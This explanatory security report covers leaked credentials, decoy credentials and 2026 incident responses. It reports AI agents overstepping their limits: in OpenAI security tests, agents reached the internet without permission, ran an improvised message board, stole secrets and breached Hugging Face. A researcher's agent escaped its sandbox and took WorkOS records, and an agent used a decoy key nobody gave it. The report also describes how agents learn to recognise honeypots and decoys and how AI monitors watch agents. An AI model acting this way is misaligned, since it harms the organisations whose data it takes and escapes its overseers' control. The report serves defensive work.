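A scanner searches new commits for text that resembles a secret. Many services give their keys a recognisable prefix or structure, so they are easy to identify. About 55% of the secrets GitGuardian found in 2025 could be matched to a specific service this way. Ordinary passwords and many private keys have no standard format, so the scanner looks for strings that seem random and examines the text around them. A machine-learning model then removes harmless lookalikes.

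The scanner can also send a request to the service to check whether a secret works. But no such check exists for 46% of the secrets that GitGuardian rates as critical, so a company that fixes only confirmed leaks will miss them. GitGuardian sells scanning that covers these secrets, but its argument is reasonable, because an attacking agent can probably work out from the surrounding code where an unfamiliar password belongs, and then try it.

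Secrets leak in internal repositories and outside code, as well as in public repositories. GitGuardian found secrets in 5.6% of public repositories and 32.2% of companies' internal ones. About 28% of the leaks its customers dealt with were entirely outside code, in places such as chat messages and support tickets. On machines infected in the second Shai-Hulud attack, each working secret appeared in about eight places on average. An agent that gets into a company's network can read many of these copies, which public scanners can't reach.

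AI agents also leak secrets. In 2025, 3.2% of the public commits that developers made with Claude Code exposed a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The gap had closed by December, after Anthropic released a newer model.

### Why leaked secrets keep working

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), a web page that accompanies the full report, gives the retest results by year.

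| Year GitGuardian found the working secret | Share still working when retested |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Owners seem to cancel a leaked secret fairly soon or not at all. Nearly 70% of the 2022 group still worked a year before the latest retest, and owners cancelled only about one in twelve of those during that year. At that rate, half of the remaining secrets would still work in almost eight years. An agent that collects three secrets from the 2022 group has a 95% chance that at least one works, if whether each secret works is independent of the others.

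Cancelling a secret can break every program that uses it, and the owner may not know which programs those are. GitGuardian says teams leave leaked secrets active because they fear outages. Some owners remove the exposed copy without cancelling the secret. GitGuardian found that some owners of Docker registries, which store packaged software, had closed public access to them while the exposed credentials still worked. Anyone who had already copied those credentials could still use them.

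Warning the owners of leaked credentials often achieves little. In a joint study with Google, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations about leaked private keys for website certificates, and fewer than 10% replied. The researchers got all the certificates revoked only after contacting the authorities that had issued them.

In automatic revocation, a scanner reports a leaked credential to the service that issued it, and the service confirms that the credential is genuine, cancels it and tells the owner. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to do this with the 14 tokens that agents found in July, because it had issued the tokens and hosted the public dataset that contained them.

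### Decoy credentials

A scanner finds leaked secrets but cannot detect whether anyone has stolen them. A decoy is a fake credential that no legitimate user needs, so any use of it raises an alarm. A thief who tries one leaves evidence, just as breaking into the filing cabinet in Saltzer and Schroeder's example damages it.

The idea of planting decoys is older than AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces it to Spitzner, who described fake accounts, files, database records and credentials, and to Juels and Rivest, who added decoy password hashes to a system's real ones. A thief who cracks the stolen hashes cannot tell which passwords are real without trying them, and trying a decoy alerts the server.

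Suppose an intruder finds 50 credentials, of which 5 are decoys, and tries some of them at random. The chance that the first two are both real is 45/50 × 44/49, or 81%, so the chance of touching a decoy is 19%. In general, with N credentials, D decoys and k attempts, the chance of touching at least one decoy is

1 − (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)

| Credentials tried | Chance of touching a decoy |
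|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 93% |

Decoys become more effective against agents because agents try more things than humans do. Most of the defences that weaken against agents weaken for the same reason. A careful human who tries two credentials will probably go unnoticed, but a group of agents that tries 20 will probably be detected. An agent that tries a decoy can warn the others, but only after setting off the alarm.

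Decoys do not prevent theft, however. In this example, the intruder tries an average of 7.5 real credentials before reaching the first decoy. Intruders also do not choose at random. In July, agents picked out the private network and repository keys from Hugging Face's secrets because they could see what these keys were for. They might not have touched a decoy with a dull name.

### Whether AI agents recognise decoys

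The calculation assumes that the intruder cannot tell decoys from real credentials. The evidence on this is mixed, and much of it concerns decoy systems (honeypots) rather than decoy credentials.

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026) reports that the security company Horizon3 tested 21 AI models on 10,962 decisions and found that they fell for deception more often than people did. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) puts the human rate at about 37%. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites another finding from the same research, that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised.

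A short explanation of the known signs can make models much better at recognising honeypots. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested three models against eleven network set-ups. The models correctly identified 19% of the honeypots without help and 97% when the prompt explained the signs. They wrongly suspected the real service 0.7% of the time. The signs appeared about equally often in both conditions, so without the explanation the models had the evidence but did not interpret it as deception.

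If an intruder recognises each decoy with probability r and tries everything else, the chance that it tries at least one of five decoys is 1 − r⁵. That is almost 100% if r is 19%, but only 14% if r is 97%. These rates may not apply to credentials, because a honeypot has to imitate a whole system and its replies can reveal that it is fake, while a decoy key is a single string that the real service can issue in its usual format.

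Attackers will presumably add such explanations to their prompts. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that some attack agents can already skip machines they suspect of being honeypots, and that developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection, which some decoys use to confuse or expose an attacking agent. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky exploit other weaknesses, such as models' biases and limited memory. Cordeiro and colleagues report that this approach protected all eleven machines in its test, but note that the attackers had no instructions for recognising deception.

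Making attackers suspect decoys can also help defenders. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an experiment with 130 professional human attackers. Those who knew that decoys might be present made less progress, even when they could not reliably identify them. Nobody has shown that this works on AI agents, and the low rate of false suspicion in *Rouxii* suggests it may not.

### Where to put a decoy

A decoy has to be somewhere the agent will look. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, built a test service with a debugging page that leaked a real key. In two runs with decoys elsewhere on the service, an agent read the real key, exported the protected records in six requests and never touched a decoy.

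Ghifiardi then changed what the debugging page contained and ran a small model 20 times in each of three set-ups.

| Debugging page | Runs that exported real records | Runs in which the system blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 |
| Contains a decoy key | 0 | 19 |

Removing the real key prevented every export, with or without a decoy. The decoy identified the attacking client so that the system could cut it off. Removing real secrets is therefore more important than installing decoys and should come first.

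The test had only 20 runs, none of which produced an export, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 16%. The prompt also included the debugging page's location, so the test did not measure whether an agent would find the decoy by itself. A larger model might behave differently.

Legitimate agents can also trigger decoys, a problem that did not arise with human users. In a further test, an agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it read the debugging page, used the decoy key instead and lost its access. If a company ran agents 400 times a day and one run in 200 did this, it would get about 730 such alarms a year, perhaps with one real intrusion among them. These alarms are still useful, because an agent that uses a key nobody gave it is already misusing the access available to it, but they do not prove that an attacker is present.

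### How three companies noticed intrusions

Hugging Face, OpenAI and the login software company WorkOS all took days to recognise intrusions by AI agents in 2026.

| Intrusion | First known access | What led to its discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server, first takeover | 26 June | A server failure | 9 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | AI-assisted review of security alerts | About 2 days or more |
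| OpenAI's package server, second takeover | 13 July | An alert about unusual account activity | 6 days |
| WorkOS | 25 October | An employee who noticed heavy use of a connected system | 5 days |

When an attacker can renew credentials, these delays usually matter more than each credential's lifetime. If detection takes six days, cutting that lifetime from 24 hours to 15 minutes shortens the attacker's access only from seven days to just over six.

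#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security alerts. The model exposed the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyse the recorded actions and work out which credentials the intruders had touched, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

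#### OpenAI

OpenAI had more warnings, but nobody connected them in time. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The scanning alert followed on 27 June and the server failure in early July. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the message board's significance at the time.

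The alert that finally led to a full response came at 12:03 on 19 July. Agents read the 956 secrets from OpenAI's central store two hours and 40 minutes later, at 14:43. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. The monitoring tool had raised the alert before one of the largest credential thefts in the incident, but responders acted too slowly to prevent it.

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its data, it did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had seen the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server. The stolen credentials helped show that the two companies were investigating one incident.

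OpenAI now has AI systems monitor its agents' reasoning and actions. It calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this calculation after the attack, when it already knew the signs.

#### WorkOS

WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) describes an agent that entered an internal sales tool on 25 October and retrieved records in bulk on 30 October. The tool was reachable from the internet, though it should not have been. It accepted a predictable credential meant only for developers' own machines and did not limit the rate of requests. Monitoring did not catch the intrusion. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system only after the bulk retrieval had ended.

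The agent took business contacts, account histories and excerpts from customer conversations. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, identified an AI-assisted attack tool but not the person running it. The company was then contacted by a security researcher who had been testing an agent with ARTEX, an open-source attack framework. The agent had escaped its sandbox. An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs.

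Stronger login rules alone could have stopped the agent, because the credential was so weak. A decoy record or key in the sales tool might also have raised an alarm during the five days before the bulk retrieval.

### The order of revocation

If a single key turns up in public code, its owner can simply cancel it, but an intruder who is still inside the system may be able to collect the replacement. The July agents read a private key for Hugging Face's repositories on two days, so they could probably have read a new one. The incidents suggest taking steps in the following order.

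1. **Stop the issue of new credentials.** Defenders close the route the intruder used, block any service that can create tokens for the intruder, and cancel stolen issuing keys. If they replace passwords first, the intruder may get the new ones.
2. **Cut existing sessions.** A login can outlast the password that opened it, and so can a device that has joined a private network. WorkOS removed public access to its tool on the day it noticed the intrusion. OpenAI shut down six containers that agents had created and at first blocked all outgoing traffic from the affected research environment.
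3. **Replace every credential the intruder could have reached.** Hugging Face began with the credentials it knew the agents had taken, then replaced others as a precaution. WorkOS also had to replace the credentials for the services connected to its sales tool.
4. **Search for leftovers.** These include accounts, stored keys and copies in public places. Defenders should save evidence before deleting anything. OpenAI would have found it harder to make the connection to Hugging Face if it had erased the agents' files unread.

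An intruder can return after the first steps to contain it, as happened at OpenAI. On 5 July, the company took the package server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its security tests on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents had reached the internet again by another route.

Replacing keys does not remove what a model has learned. OpenAI reports that the agents that rebuilt the message board ran on a model that had trained while the first board was available. Later in July, OpenAI stopped using the model and restricted access to its stored parameters. An organisation whose own agent causes a breach may therefore have to withdraw the model as well as revoke its access.

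### Automatic revocation and its cost

People cannot complete these steps in seconds, but software can take the first protective action. In Ghifiardi's cloud test, a login to a decoy service raised an alert. A separate program confirmed that the alert came from the real sensor, then removed the password from the alert and signed it. A gateway checked the signature, rejected repeated alerts and any more than 30 seconds old, and blocked the client for 15 minutes.

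The gateway refused the attacker's next request at most 303 milliseconds after the login began, even though the attacker had a valid key. Another client completed all 100 of its requests. This was one observation on a small test system, but it shows that a defender can block an intruder before knowing which credentials the intruder holds.

Checking the alert is essential, because an attacker who could forge one could shut out legitimate users. The gateway must also identify clients accurately. If it identifies them by network address and 200 employees share an address, a single decoy alarm could block them all.

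OpenAI's new procedure gives people more time, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. At the average rate in July, agents could take about 320 actions in the hour before the pause. OpenAI is working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

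Whether to act automatically depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss that immediate action would prevent, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Automatic action is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If one alarm in 100 is real, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if the loss prevented by the real one is more than 99 times the loss caused by a false one. Pausing one agent for 15 minutes may easily meet that condition, but cancelling an issuing key that every program depends on may not, unless the company has practised replacing it and can do so without a long outage.

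In May 2026, Composio, a supplier to Mintlify, which hosts software documentation, reported a security incident. Although Mintlify had found no sign of an intrusion into its own systems, it disabled the affected features, revoked its own credentials with Composio and tried to revoke those of its customers. Customers lost the features, but waiting for proof would have left any stolen credentials usable.

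Blocking an agent can reveal that it has been detected. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* tests an alternative in which a router sends a confirmed attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Defenders then have time to watch the attacker work without it touching the real system. This does not replace revocation, because the attacker may use a stolen credential elsewhere.

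### Testing defences with the defender's own agents

OpenAI has begun to follow its own advice to test defences continually with AI agents. It is developing tools that use its models to test its research environments regularly. Its existing security teams are running the first assessments, and it plans to make the testing more autonomous and continuous. It is also adding decoys and automated probes that check whether its controls work.

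Such tests can cover detection and revocation as well as prevention. For example, a company could put a harmless test token in a public repository and measure how long it takes to cancel the token. It could also have an agent use a decoy on a Saturday night and see whether anyone responds.

Frequent testing shortens the time that an accidental gap stays open. If a company tests every t days and each test finds a given gap with probability q, the average time to discovery is

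t × (1/q − 1/2)

With q at 30%, weekly tests take about 20 days on average to find a gap, and daily tests take about three. This assumes the tests are independent. An agent that repeats the same search every day may miss the same gap every day, so the company should vary the models and their starting points.

Testing can itself lead to intrusions. The WorkOS intrusion began with a researcher's test, and the Hugging Face intrusion began with a test by OpenAI. Test agents therefore need the same limits on credentials and network access as any other agent, and staff need a reliable way to stop them. OpenAI is building a system that can halt tests by workload, type of agent or task.

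It is safer to let test agents set off decoy alarms, and check each alarm against the test schedule, than to exempt them to reduce false alarms. An exemption would also cover an attacker who stole a test agent's credential. The schedule should be stored where the test agents cannot change it.
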